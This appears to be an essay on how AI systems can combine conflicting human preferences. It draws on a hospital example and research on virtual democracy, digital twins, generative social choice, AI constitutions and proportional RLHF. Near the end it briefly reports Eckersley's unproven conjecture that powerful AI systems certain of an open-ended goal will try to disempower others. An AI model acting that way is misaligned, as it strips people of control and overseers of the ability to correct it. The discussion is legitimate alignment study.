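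One rule is to rank anything unimagined low. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) shows how to make this precise by adding an outcome that means "none of the above" and giving it its own utility, which is lower for people who fear the unknown and higher for people whom it excites. For example, a patient might choose between two medicines, where success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0. The old medicine has a 70% chance of success and has never had an unforeseen effect, so its expected utility is 0.7. The new one has an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance of failure and a 10% chance of an effect nobody has foreseen. If that effect has utility u, the new medicine's expected utility is 0.8 + 0.1u. The patient should take the new medicine if u is above −1, which is as far below failure as success is above it.

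The danger is setting u too low. Karni and Vierø contrast their model with one by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which any action that could lead to an unfavourable surprise ranks below every action that couldn't. Someone who followed that model would refuse the new medicine over a one-in-a-million chance of an unwelcome surprise, and the first patients offered ether would have had their operations without it. Armstrong's milder suggestion is to give strange situations a small penalty that other considerations can outweigh.

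Another rule leaves gaps in a person's preferences unfilled and lets the system choose any option unless the person prefers another. This avoids inventing preferences, but a series of permitted choices can leave people worse off. Suppose a patient in ward A gets a free newspaper and can't say whether ward A or ward B is better, with or without the newspaper. The system may move the patient to B, then later back to A without the newspaper, which is worse than where they started. The system can prevent this by recording what the patient has given up and never leaving them with something worse. But when thousands of people each have gaps, the rule may permit almost anything. If the system waits until no gap could affect the choice, it may never act.

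The last rule is to keep options open. Where people haven't yet decided what they want, Yudkowsky would have the AI wait for them, and if the uncertainty becomes too great, call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This suits decisions that can wait, but a family that arrives at three in the morning can't, and if the system does nothing, they may learn what happened by finding an empty bed. Keeping options open also costs money, and somebody has to choose which options are worth the expense.

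The choice between these rules should depend on whether the hospital can undo a decision and what would be lost by waiting. The hospital can try a new visiting timetable for a month, which gives people experience of it as well as time to think. It should use a lower value of u for a medicine that might have permanent effects. For the phone calls, it could ask patients on admission how they would like their families to hear bad news, and have a nurse call whenever the patient hasn't said.

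### When the unknown turns up

When Columbus set out for India, he could consider shipwreck, turning back or arriving, but not reaching a continent that Europeans didn't know about. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ask how people's beliefs and preferences should change after such a discovery, which adds to the list of possibilities, whereas new information in ordinary Bayesian updating rules possibilities out.

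Their theory describes each state of the world by the outcome that every action would have in it. With two medicines and two outcomes, there are four states. If doctors discover a third outcome, such as a new side effect, there are nine. Under the theory, the old outcomes keep their utilities and the old states keep their relative probabilities. If the four old states had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the five new states get 10% between them, the old ones fall to 36%, 27%, 18% and 9%. The theory doesn't determine how likely the new states are or how bad the side effect is, so those have to come from evidence and from the patient.

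Karni and Vierø's later model adds beliefs about what remains unknown. A discovery can lead people to believe that less remains to be found, or more. Each newly mapped region left less of the Earth to explore, whereas discovering the structure of DNA showed scientists how much more there was to learn.

A discovery can also change what we know about the old outcomes. Suppose doctors notice the side effect in records showing that the medicine fails more often than they had thought. The ratio of success to failure should then change too. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows for this by combining the longer list with ordinary updating. It treats the fixed ratios as the special case in which the discovery rules out none of the old possibilities.

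The assumption that people keep their old attitudes to risk is convenient, and *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) still lists it among the key axioms. Karni and Vierø report mixed evidence for it. One experiment found no reason to reject it. Another found that people's attitudes to risk changed after they had dealt with a situation they didn't fully understand, though critics suspect the participants were still worrying about further surprises.

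If the assumption holds, a system can add a new outcome without asking people about everything again. Suppose Ann valued X at 10 and Y at 0. When Z is added, the system can ask her what chance of X, with Z otherwise, would be as good as getting Y for certain. If she says 90%, then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × Z = 0, so Z is worth −90. Her preference for X over Y stays as strong as it was, whereas rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 to 1 could change its strength.

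This works for people who had never considered Z, and for people who lacked the concepts to understand it until someone explained it. It doesn't work if Ann finds Z incomparable with X and Y, because no percentage would then be the right answer. It also fails when the new outcome changes what the person values. After the operation, the deaf patient may value silence, music and old friends differently, so the system would have to ask about those again.

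## Can predicted preferences stand in for people who were not asked?

Asking Ann about Z takes a minute, but a hospital with 2,000 staff and many more patients can't ask all of them about every new option. Some people, such as a patient who arrives unconscious, can't answer. A system could instead predict what each person would say. In the usual design, called virtual democracy, the system learns a model of each person from their past answers. When a new decision comes up, it uses each model to predict how that person would rank the options, then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

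### Letting models vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an early version for self-driving cars whose brakes fail. They used 18.25 million choices between pairs of accidents, made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 per person. The accidents differed in features such as the number, age and gender of the victims. Each person's model was a list of weights, one per feature, and an accident's score was the weighted sum of its features.

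A car in an emergency has no time to run a million people's models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights in advance. They proved that, with an averaged model of this type, the option with the highest score is a winner under the Borda rule, the Copeland rule and many other familiar voting rules. This makes the system fast, but only because the averaged model treats differences between people as random variation around one set of scores. It leaves out the kind of disagreement that makes voting rules give different results.

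Averaging can also give a minority less than its share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population of two groups, each with its own weights. Suppose the smaller group has 30% of the people, and picture each group's weights as an arrow, with both arrows the same length. If the arrows are at right angles, the averaged model gives the minority's answer in about 26% of the cases where the groups disagree. If they are 150 degrees apart, this falls to about 13%, so the minority has less influence the more it disagrees. The groups could also misreport their weights to get better results. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever this settles into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute. The majority would also win every dispute if each case were decided by a separate majority vote, so the minority does better under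 averaging than under voting if both groups report their weights honestly.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead consults every model at each decision, and looks for voting rules that give groups a proportional say over a series of decisions. It built models of whole countries from the Moral Machine data and tested such rules on them. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) notes that decisions made this way may be inconsistent with one another. For example, a patient who was denied a bed on Monday might reasonably object if a similar patient got one on Tuesday.

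*WeBuildAI* (2019) applied virtual democracy to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which organisation should receive each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees built models of their own views, and the models' rankings were combined using the Borda rule. The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. This is some evidence that the models were good, although people can also be confident in a model that mispredicts cases they haven't thought about.

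### Simulated ratings and an explicit formula

Conitzer and colleagues propose a similar design for chatbots. A model receives a prompt, a possible answer and a description of a person, and predicts how that person would rate the answer. People could give training feedback in any form, including plain comments, which a language model would convert into ratings. The system then takes a large set of descriptions that represents the people affected, predicts a rating for each, and combines the ratings with a formula called a welfare function. The result can serve as the reward in training, or a live chatbot could write many candidate answers to each question and return the one that wins a simulated vote.

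Suppose the system predicts that three people would rate answer A at 10, 10 and 4, and that all three would rate answer B at 5. Under a formula that adds up the ratings, A wins by 24 to 15. Under one that counts only the least satisfied person's rating, B wins by 5 to 4. Developers have to pick a formula, and other people can see which one they picked. Both formulas require a given rating to mean the same thing for everyone.

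A standard reward model predicts people's preferences and combines them in one step. Halpern and colleagues point out that it has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and new people, and its scores also combine the annotators' conflicting views, roughly by the Borda rule. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes it as a voting rule that also scores options nobody has voted on. If such a model gives a high score to an answer that many people hate, developers can't easily tell whether it mispredicted their preferences or other people's preferences outweighed theirs. When prediction and combination are separate steps, developers can compare the predictions with real people's ratings before combining them.

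The advantage depends on how well the system can tell people apart. Conitzer and colleagues note that without descriptions of people, their model reduces to an ordinary reward model. It will also be nearly equivalent to one if the descriptions are included but have little effect on the predictions.

### When a model also writes the options

Voting rules need a list of options, but nobody can list every sentence that a hospital might put in a policy. In 2023 Sara Fish and colleagues introduced generative social choice, in which a language model writes statements that a group of people would approve of and predicts how much each person would approve of them.

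Suppose 100 employees have written down what they think about machines phoning families after a death, and the hospital wants five statements to represent them, one for every 20 people. The model first writes a statement whose 20th-highest rating among the employees is as high as possible. The system assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest and sets them aside. It then repeats the process with the remaining employees until everyone has a statement.

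Fish and colleagues proved that this gives every sufficiently large group a kind of fair representation. There can't be 20 people who all rate the same other statement at 8 or more but each rate the statement they got below 8. If there were, all 20 would still have been waiting when the first of them got a statement, so the model could have written the one they all rate at 8 or more. The statement it did write must therefore have had at least 20 ratings of 8 or more. The first person to get a statement was among the 20 who liked it most, so that person must also rate it at 8 or more, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any other rating.

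The proof assumes that the model writes and predicts perfectly, though later work by Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia extends the guarantee to models that do so only approximately. In a trial using a survey about personalised chatbots, 93 of 100 participants felt that five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". But one suitable statement out of the five could satisfy a participant, which is much easier to achieve than getting 100 people to accept one policy.

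Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, is designed to find a statement that a small group can accept. Each member writes an opinion on a political or social question. One model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a winner from these predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that, like ranked pairs, can handle majority cycles. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts and hold another simulated vote.

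The research involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population gave similar results.

An earlier system by Michiel Bakker and colleagues worked better when it used predicted approval to choose among draft statements than when it skipped that step. But when the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, so other people's opinions were a poor substitute for their own.

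### How closely do digital twins match people?

A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about one person to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that early twins based on interviews scored 83% on the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes. A score of 100% means predicting people's answers as accurately as they repeat their own when asked again. But a model given only people's demographics scored 74%.

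Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared their answers on 164 outcomes with those of their twins. They measured accuracy by the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, so a twin that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

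| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Model with no information about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Model with the person's answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The extra answers helped the model tell people apart slightly better, but didn't significantly improve its accuracy over demographics alone. Accuracy can look high because many people give similar answers. If everyone rates a plan at 5, 6 or 7, a model that always predicts 6 will never be off by more than one point. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires. Many models stayed close to what they would predict for people in general, and even GPT-4, the most convincing exception, had limited success.

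Peng and colleagues also found that answers varied less from twin to twin than from person to person on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. The twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts and didn't show the decoy effect. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on the best results from GPT-4.1.

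Even the twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as inaccurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. Matching the real average wouldn't be enough anyway, because simulated answers can do that and still get individuals, or the differences between groups, wrong (*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, 2026).

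### GPT-5.4 and the choice between two lives

Language models have done better at predicting what most people prefer. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used 28 short stories about complete lives, covering each person's work, family and death. They varied details such as income and age at death, and asked a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, collecting 29,748 choices. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing the human results, so the model couldn't have learned the answers from its training data.

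Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about two thirds of the time. The model's answer therefore predicts a stranger's choice better than another person's answer does. This is partly because people's answers are noisy. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time.

After allowing for this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people's real preferences between the two lives split 80% to 20% on average. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's choice in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, though both figures have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. When it answered directly, the value it placed on a longer life or an easier job, measured in income, was within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, it predicted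 choices slightly better, but these values were further from people's.

The study gives much less support to predictions about individuals. Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things such as money, work and risk. Neither version meaningfully improved the results. The researchers say they cannot establish that the predictions reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

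If a system used GPT-5.4 to vote for 1,000 people, it might therefore cast nearly the same vote 1,000 times. It would usually choose what the majority wants, but a real split of 800 to 200 could look almost unanimous. This would be a problem for ranked pairs and maximal lotteries, which depend on the size of each majority, and for anyone who wants to know how many people would object.

### People whose answers change

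Some individuals are hard to predict because their own answers vary. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children they had, how much they drank and how many years of life a transplant would give them. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session.

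On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were difficult. A model that always predicted a person's usual answer would be wrong that often. Some people also changed how much weight they gave to each feature. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. These models also tended to get worse for the unstable people over time after training. A model trained on everyone's answers had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more errors for every group.

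Many of the more stable people relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been tired, in which case a system should prefer their earlier answers, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should prefer the later ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. The system could ask people why they changed, which seems worth doing before it uses a model of them to allocate kidneys.

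### Which errors cancel out

Wrong predictions about individuals don't always lead to a wrong decision for the group. Suppose 60% of a large staff prefer plan A and 40% prefer plan B. A system predicts each person's preference correctly 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and equally common in both groups. It will predict that about 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the staff prefer A. The predicted lead is smaller than the true lead, but A is still likely to win, and becomes more likely to win as the staff gets larger.

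Now suppose the system is biased towards B, and correctly predicts the preferences of 90% of B's supporters but only 60% of A's. It will predict that 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the staff prefer A, so B wins. This system is correct for 72% of people, which makes it more accurate than the first one, but it chooses the wrong plan. Simulating more people would only make the wrong result more certain.

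The same is true of ratings. If every prediction contains a shared error b, as well as an independent error with standard deviation s, then the average of n predictions has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

With b = 0.35 and s = 1, this is 0.22 for 10 people and 0.12 for 1,000. Increasing the number of people from 1,000 to a million barely reduces it, because only the second term depends on that number.

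A shared error does no harm if it affects every option equally. If all the twins rate everything one point too high, the ranking stays the same. But if twins are too favourable towards algorithms, the error could easily decide whether a machine or a nurse phones the families. The order of the options can also cause a shared error. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the life stories influenced it about five times as strongly as it influenced people, and in the opposite direction. Developers can deal with this by asking the question in both orders, but a general bias towards algorithms is harder to remove.

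Some voting rules are less sensitive than others to independent prediction errors. In 2019 Anson Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda rule is likely to give the same result for noisy predictions as for people's true rankings. They also proved that majority-consistent rules, which follow the majority ranking whenever it has no cycles, lack this robustness. A few wrong predictions can reverse a narrow majority, whereas a Borda score averages many comparisons. This is a good reason to use the Borda rule in virtual democracy despite its weaknesses, but the rule does not protect against errors that all the models share.

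Twins that are too similar to each other create a different problem. In the earlier example, three people would rate answer A at 10, 10 and 4, and answer B at 5 each. If each prediction is halfway between the person's true rating and the group's average, which is 8 for A, the predicted ratings for A are 9, 9 and 6. The total is still correct, but a formula that protects the least satisfied person now chooses A instead of B, because the predictions overstate that person's rating of A.

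Changes of mind can produce either independent or shared errors. Tiredness and distraction probably affect people fairly independently. But if a whole ward gets used to a new visiting timetable, the models that the system trained beforehand will all be wrong in the same direction.

### What can be checked when an outcome is new

Developers can detect shared errors by asking some real people. Suppose the twins of 2,000 employees give a plan an average rating of 7.0. The hospital then asks 100 randomly chosen employees, who give it an average of 5.8, while their twins give it 6.9. The twins seem to overrate the plan by 1.1, so a better estimate for the whole staff is 7.0 minus 1.1, or 5.9.

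If the twins' predictions correlate only weakly with people's real answers, however, they add little to the 100 real answers. With a correlation of 0.2, even the best correction of this kind reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 0.2², or 4%. The hospital would learn about as much by asking 104 people without using twins. Twins seem more useful for narrowing down a long list of options before people see it, as in the Habermas Machine, where people can reject a bad suggestion.

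The same check works for a new outcome that people can judge from a description. The system records its predictions, then asks a random sample of people. Past accuracy is a poor substitute for this check, because a model may do well only on familiar questions. The twins in the study by Peng and colleagues strongly tended to accept default options in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the older experiment.

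*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) calculates how many sampled answers a system needs before its collective choices reliably reflect a population. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many answers, and a system that can choose among more complex policies also needs more answers. This guarantee assumes that the sampled issues come from the same distribution as the issues the system will decide. Conitzer and colleagues likewise expect their simulated ratings to work only for people, prompts and answers like those in the training data.

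Developers can partly simulate a new topic by leaving an existing one out of training. For example, they could train the twins on everything except questions about machines that talk to patients, then test them on those questions. Good results would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the twins can handle a topic unlike any known one.

When nobody can yet judge an outcome, the predictions can't be compared with real answers. Asking people anyway would show only whether the twins can predict what people say on the spot. If the system predicts idealised preferences, the person can't confirm the prediction either. Agreement between several language models is also weak evidence, because models trained on much the same text may share errors. The system can at least check whether its prediction changes with the wording, the order of the options or the choice of model, and should treat the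 preference as missing if it does. A stable prediction could still be wrong, so the cautious rules for missing preferences should apply to it too.

The unconscious patient is a harder case because the hospital has to act before it can ask what they want. A prediction may be one of the few pieces of evidence it has, but one based mainly on the patient's age, sex and religion is a guess about people like the patient. The system should label it as a guess, give more weight to anything the patient has told their family or doctors, and ask the patient as soon as they wake up.

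## Should the system aim at a single combined preference at all?

Suppose the hospital correctly predicts that the unconscious patient would refuse an operation, but the prediction doesn't include the reason. The patient may have a religious objection, fear the pain, or worry about the bill. A doctor would respond differently to each reason, by respecting the objection, offering better pain relief, or finding out whether the patient would have to pay anything. A system that stores only the refusal can't tell these cases apart.

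Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. They say people construct preferences from reasons, values and social norms, so a preference is only a thin summary of what matters to someone. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of human ratings. A user wrote a sentence containing nonsense words, and two chatbot answers politely asked what it meant. The annotator preferred the longer answer, and wrote that the shorter one sounded snarky because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Without that explanation, the choice might suggest that the annotator liked detail.

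Combining preferences can make this worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Designers can learn from this what users enjoy, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot should do, and a fair rule might give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice insults aimed at a minority, a majority vote will label those insults harmless.

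Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to building one powerful system that maximises humanity's combined preferences. They think the calculation would be intractable, that no developer has an incentive to be impartial, and that the system would concentrate enormous power. They prefer many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people affected could agree to. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. An assistant would admit when it doesn't know what a user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others.

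Norms are attractive because people can agree on one without agreeing on a scale of value. Patients and nurses might all accept that nobody should move a patient at night without a medical reason, some because they care about sleep and others because they care about safe handovers. They don't have to agree on how to weigh a patient's sleep against the need to free a bed.

### Does agreeing on norms avoid aggregation?

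If everyone agrees, the system doesn't have to combine their preferences. But full agreement is rare, and requiring it is itself an aggregation rule. It gives each person a veto, which favours whoever likes things as they are.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms people *would* agree to. To identify these norms, the system has to estimate what each person would gain from each one, so it still has to consider preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which also bases alignment on agreement, assumes that agreements aim at mutual benefit, which it defines by people's preferences or welfare, perhaps combined in some nonstandard way.

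Another objection, raised in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), is that a fair negotiation between parties with harmful values may endorse those values. The paper proposes a non-negotiable floor that would rule out many preferences people actually have. This would protect people whom the parties agree to mistreat, but someone has to decide where to set the floor.

Constitutions for AI systems are a good test of whether relying on norms avoids aggregating preferences. A constitution here is a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. AI judgements based on these principles also replace some of the human labels. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said the company has been open that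 the document doesn't flow "from the governed", according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project involving Anthropic, let members of the public propose principles and vote on them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. The vote was still a form of aggregation, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that it involves a kind of majority rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the process offers no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results from social choice theory.

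Bell and colleagues replace the vote with text processing. A language model splits people's written statements into single principles. The system groups similar principles, using a method meant to keep different groups of contributors represented, and summarises the most central ones in each group. It then keeps the summaries nearest the centre of the whole collection, as a rough proxy for consensus. In a comparison, people preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from preferences alone. But this last selection step could remove a principle that matters only to a minority, even if the grouping step had protected it.

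Voting on principles can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the patient, the nurse and the surgeon vote on three of them:

- Patients may ask the system about anything.
- The system answers every question that patients may ask.
- Only doctors tell patients how long they are likely to live.

The patient rejects the last principle, the nurse rejects the one about asking, and the surgeon rejects the one about answering. Each person's view is consistent, and each principle passes by two votes to one. But together the three principles both require the system to tell patients how long they will live and forbid it from doing so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes using constitutions as a move from combining preferences to combining judgements, where consistency becomes a central concern.

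A system may aggregate again when it applies the constitution. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a method in which each principle counts as a vote for one of two answers or as an abstention. The majority wins, and ties go to the answer labeled A.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, admit that whoever designs the public process makes value judgements before the public has authorised any. They suggest that a constitution record disagreement by marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include a minority version beside the main one, and the same drafters would write both so that the minority version is not worse written. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, concerns values and not facts, and belongs to an identifiable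 group. The record would also show if the same group keeps losing.

In their simulations, the process stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding body. That condition is demanding, and the process would need a way to meet it. Somebody would also have to decide how the system should act on a contested provision, because the constitution wouldn't specify this. The system might present both views, use the main one by default, or ask a person.

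So a system that uses norms still has to aggregate preferences, but over norms instead of individual decisions. This is an improvement in some ways, because there are far fewer norms than decisions, and a patient can read a norm and object to it, which nobody can do with the weights of a reward model. But agreement on a norm may not settle a decision, as when two patients accept the same norm about intensive care and both need the last bed.

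### Objectives that stay uncertain

Another argument against a single objective starts from conflicts between moral principles. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of them can be illustrated with welfare numbers, where 100 is a wonderful life and anything from 1 to 3 is barely worth living:

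- Start with a small population at 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding a vast number of people at 1 doesn't make things worse.
- Giving everyone 2 instead is at least as good, if the added group is large enough.
- Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better.
- The original population at 100 is at least as good as any population at 3, however large.

Each statement sounds reasonable, but together they form a cycle. The first three imply that the vast population at 3 is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth.

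Eckersley argues that any complete ranking of outcomes must break a principle that people find hard to give up. He thinks it would be irresponsible to choose which principle to break while there is so much moral uncertainty and so little political consensus, so a system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have such a ranking. Hospitals face these decisions when they divide money among extending lives, improving lives and providing fertility treatment. Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because their answers will contain the same conflict.

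He suggests two ways to keep the objective uncertain. One is to leave gaps in the ranking. At least two of the comparisons in the cycle must then stay open, because if only one were open, transitivity and the other comparisons would settle it.

The other is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the n principles in a cycle, so the chances of breaking them add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a chance of 1/n or more of being broken, which is 25% or more for the four principles above.

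The main objection to leaving gaps, according to Eckersley, is that the system still has to act. He lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, but says none is ideal. If the system always filled the gaps in one consistent way, its choices would follow a complete ranking and so break one of the principles.

One of his rules for probabilities is more useful. The system takes the option most likely to be best if it leads by a clear enough margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Suppose it gives a one-third probability to each of the three rankings of hospital improvements in the first section. There is then a two-thirds probability that single rooms are better than night nurses, and the same probability that night nurses are better than the theatre and that the theatre is better than single rooms. Each option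 has a one-third chance of being best, so the system asks. That seems right, but the person it asks has to decide how to spend this year's budget while philosophers still disagree.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems will nearly always try to disempower others if they are certain of an open-ended goal, and mostly won't if they are uncertain. He offers no proof. If the conjecture is true, it is a strong reason to prefer uncertain goals, even when they are awkward to act on.

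### Several systems instead of one

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups with different preferences could have different AI systems, much as diners who disagree about a restaurant can split up. Designers could form the groups in advance, for example by country, or collect everyone's feedback and then group people by their answers. A group that felt badly served could also build its own system.

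*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a version for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from a pool of submissions. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Having three constitutions leaves room for differences, though the council would still need a voting rule to pick them.

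Separate systems work when one person's choice hardly affects anyone else. The hospital's chatbot can be blunt with one patient and gentle with another. But two systems can't give the last bed to different patients, and wards with incompatible rules about infection would endanger each other's patients. Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals may conflict.

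### Representing groups in proportion

A single system can also vary what it does, so that each group gets its way some of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a case where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Standard RLHF without a penalty for changing the model will always give the first answer, and so will Nash learning, the method that aims at a maximal lottery.

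Picking a random person and following their first choice would be exactly proportional, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each option first. If half of a group ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B. But A is the favourite of half the group in the first case and of nobody in the second.

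Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A in every comparison, so A can't have more first places than its share of the vote against its toughest rival. Their method gives each option a probability proportional to this limit. For the 100 delegates and four budgets from the section on cycles, the results are:

| Budget | Delegates who rank it first | Share against toughest rival | Probability |
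|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 45% | 34.6% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 23.1% |
| C | 45% | 45% | 34.6% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 7.7% |

The limits add up to 130%, so the method divides each by 1.3. This guarantees every group at least 1/1.3, or 77%, of its proportional share. C's and D's supporters get exactly 77% of theirs, while A's and B's get more than their full share. A maximal lottery would give D no chance.

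With only two options, the method is exactly proportional, but with more, its guarantee can be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method based on pairwise comparisons can always guarantee a group more than 2/M of its share, which is 20% of its share for ten options. The method also prevents a group with a share w of the population from pushing its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, so a fifth of the people can't push it above 60%.

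However, the proportional method will often pass over an option that would beat every other in head-to-head majority votes. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the film chosen by standard RLHF to a random film 78% of the time, but some groups' favourites had no chance of being chosen. People preferred the proportional method's choices to a random film only 60% of the time, but every group got at least 49% of its share. Designers can adjust a setting to choose a point between these extremes. When the researchers trained a language model on simulated opinions about ten colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share, so the method may be much less proportional in practice.

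The guarantee depends only on first choices, and it requires the method to give every group's favourite some chance, even if most people hate it. It also makes little sense for questions of fact. If 10% of annotators believe an outdated dose is correct, the chatbot shouldn't recommend it to 10% of patients. When the hospital makes a single decision for everyone, such as where to build the operating theatre, proportionality means a lottery in which one group wins everything.

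### Letting people respond to one another

In iterated voting, people see the result after each round and can change their votes until nobody wants to. This treats strategic voting as a way to reach a stable outcome rather than a form of cheating.

If each of the 23 voters in the first section votes for one option, B starts with nine votes, A with eight and C with six. C's supporters see that C is losing, so the four who prefer A to B switch to A and the other two switch to B. A now wins by 12 to 11, and no single voter can get a result they prefer by switching their vote.

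But the result is stable only against voters who act alone. Fifteen of the 23 prefer C to A, and if they all vote for C, C wins. Then the 13 who prefer B to C can organise to elect B, and after that the 12 who prefer A to B can organise to elect A. When there is a majority cycle, organised groups can keep changing the winner in this way indefinitely, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

Bargaining lets people trade as well as vote. John Nash proposed in 1950 that a fair bargain maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Suppose two wards share a physiotherapist's ten hours a week and each values every hour equally. Without a deal, the first ward would get two hours, the second would get six, and two would go unused. If the first ward gets x hours, the product of the gains is (x − 2)(4 − x), which is largest when x is 3, so the first ward gets three hours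 and the second gets seven. If each ward got four hours without a deal, the bargain would give them five each.

Nash's rule doesn't need interpersonal comparisons, because doubling one ward's utilities doubles the product for every possible division and leaves the best one unchanged. But if the fallback, which is what happens without an agreement, is unfair, the bargain will reflect that unfairness. Two traders can fall back on not trading, but two wards that share a physiotherapist have no such natural fallback. The hospital has to choose one for them, which means making part of the decision itself.

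Time is another limit. Patients who need a bed tonight can't hold five rounds of voting, and the unconscious patient can't take part at all. AI proxies trained on people's preferences could vote or bargain in their place within seconds. The result would then depend on how well the proxies predict people's choices, as well as on the voting rule and the fallback.

### Combining preferences in the open

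Any system that serves several people has some way of handling their conflicting wishes, even if its designers didn't choose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that AI training already implements a voting rule, often by accident. This is a good reason to choose the rule deliberately, since people can't challenge a rule they don't know about.

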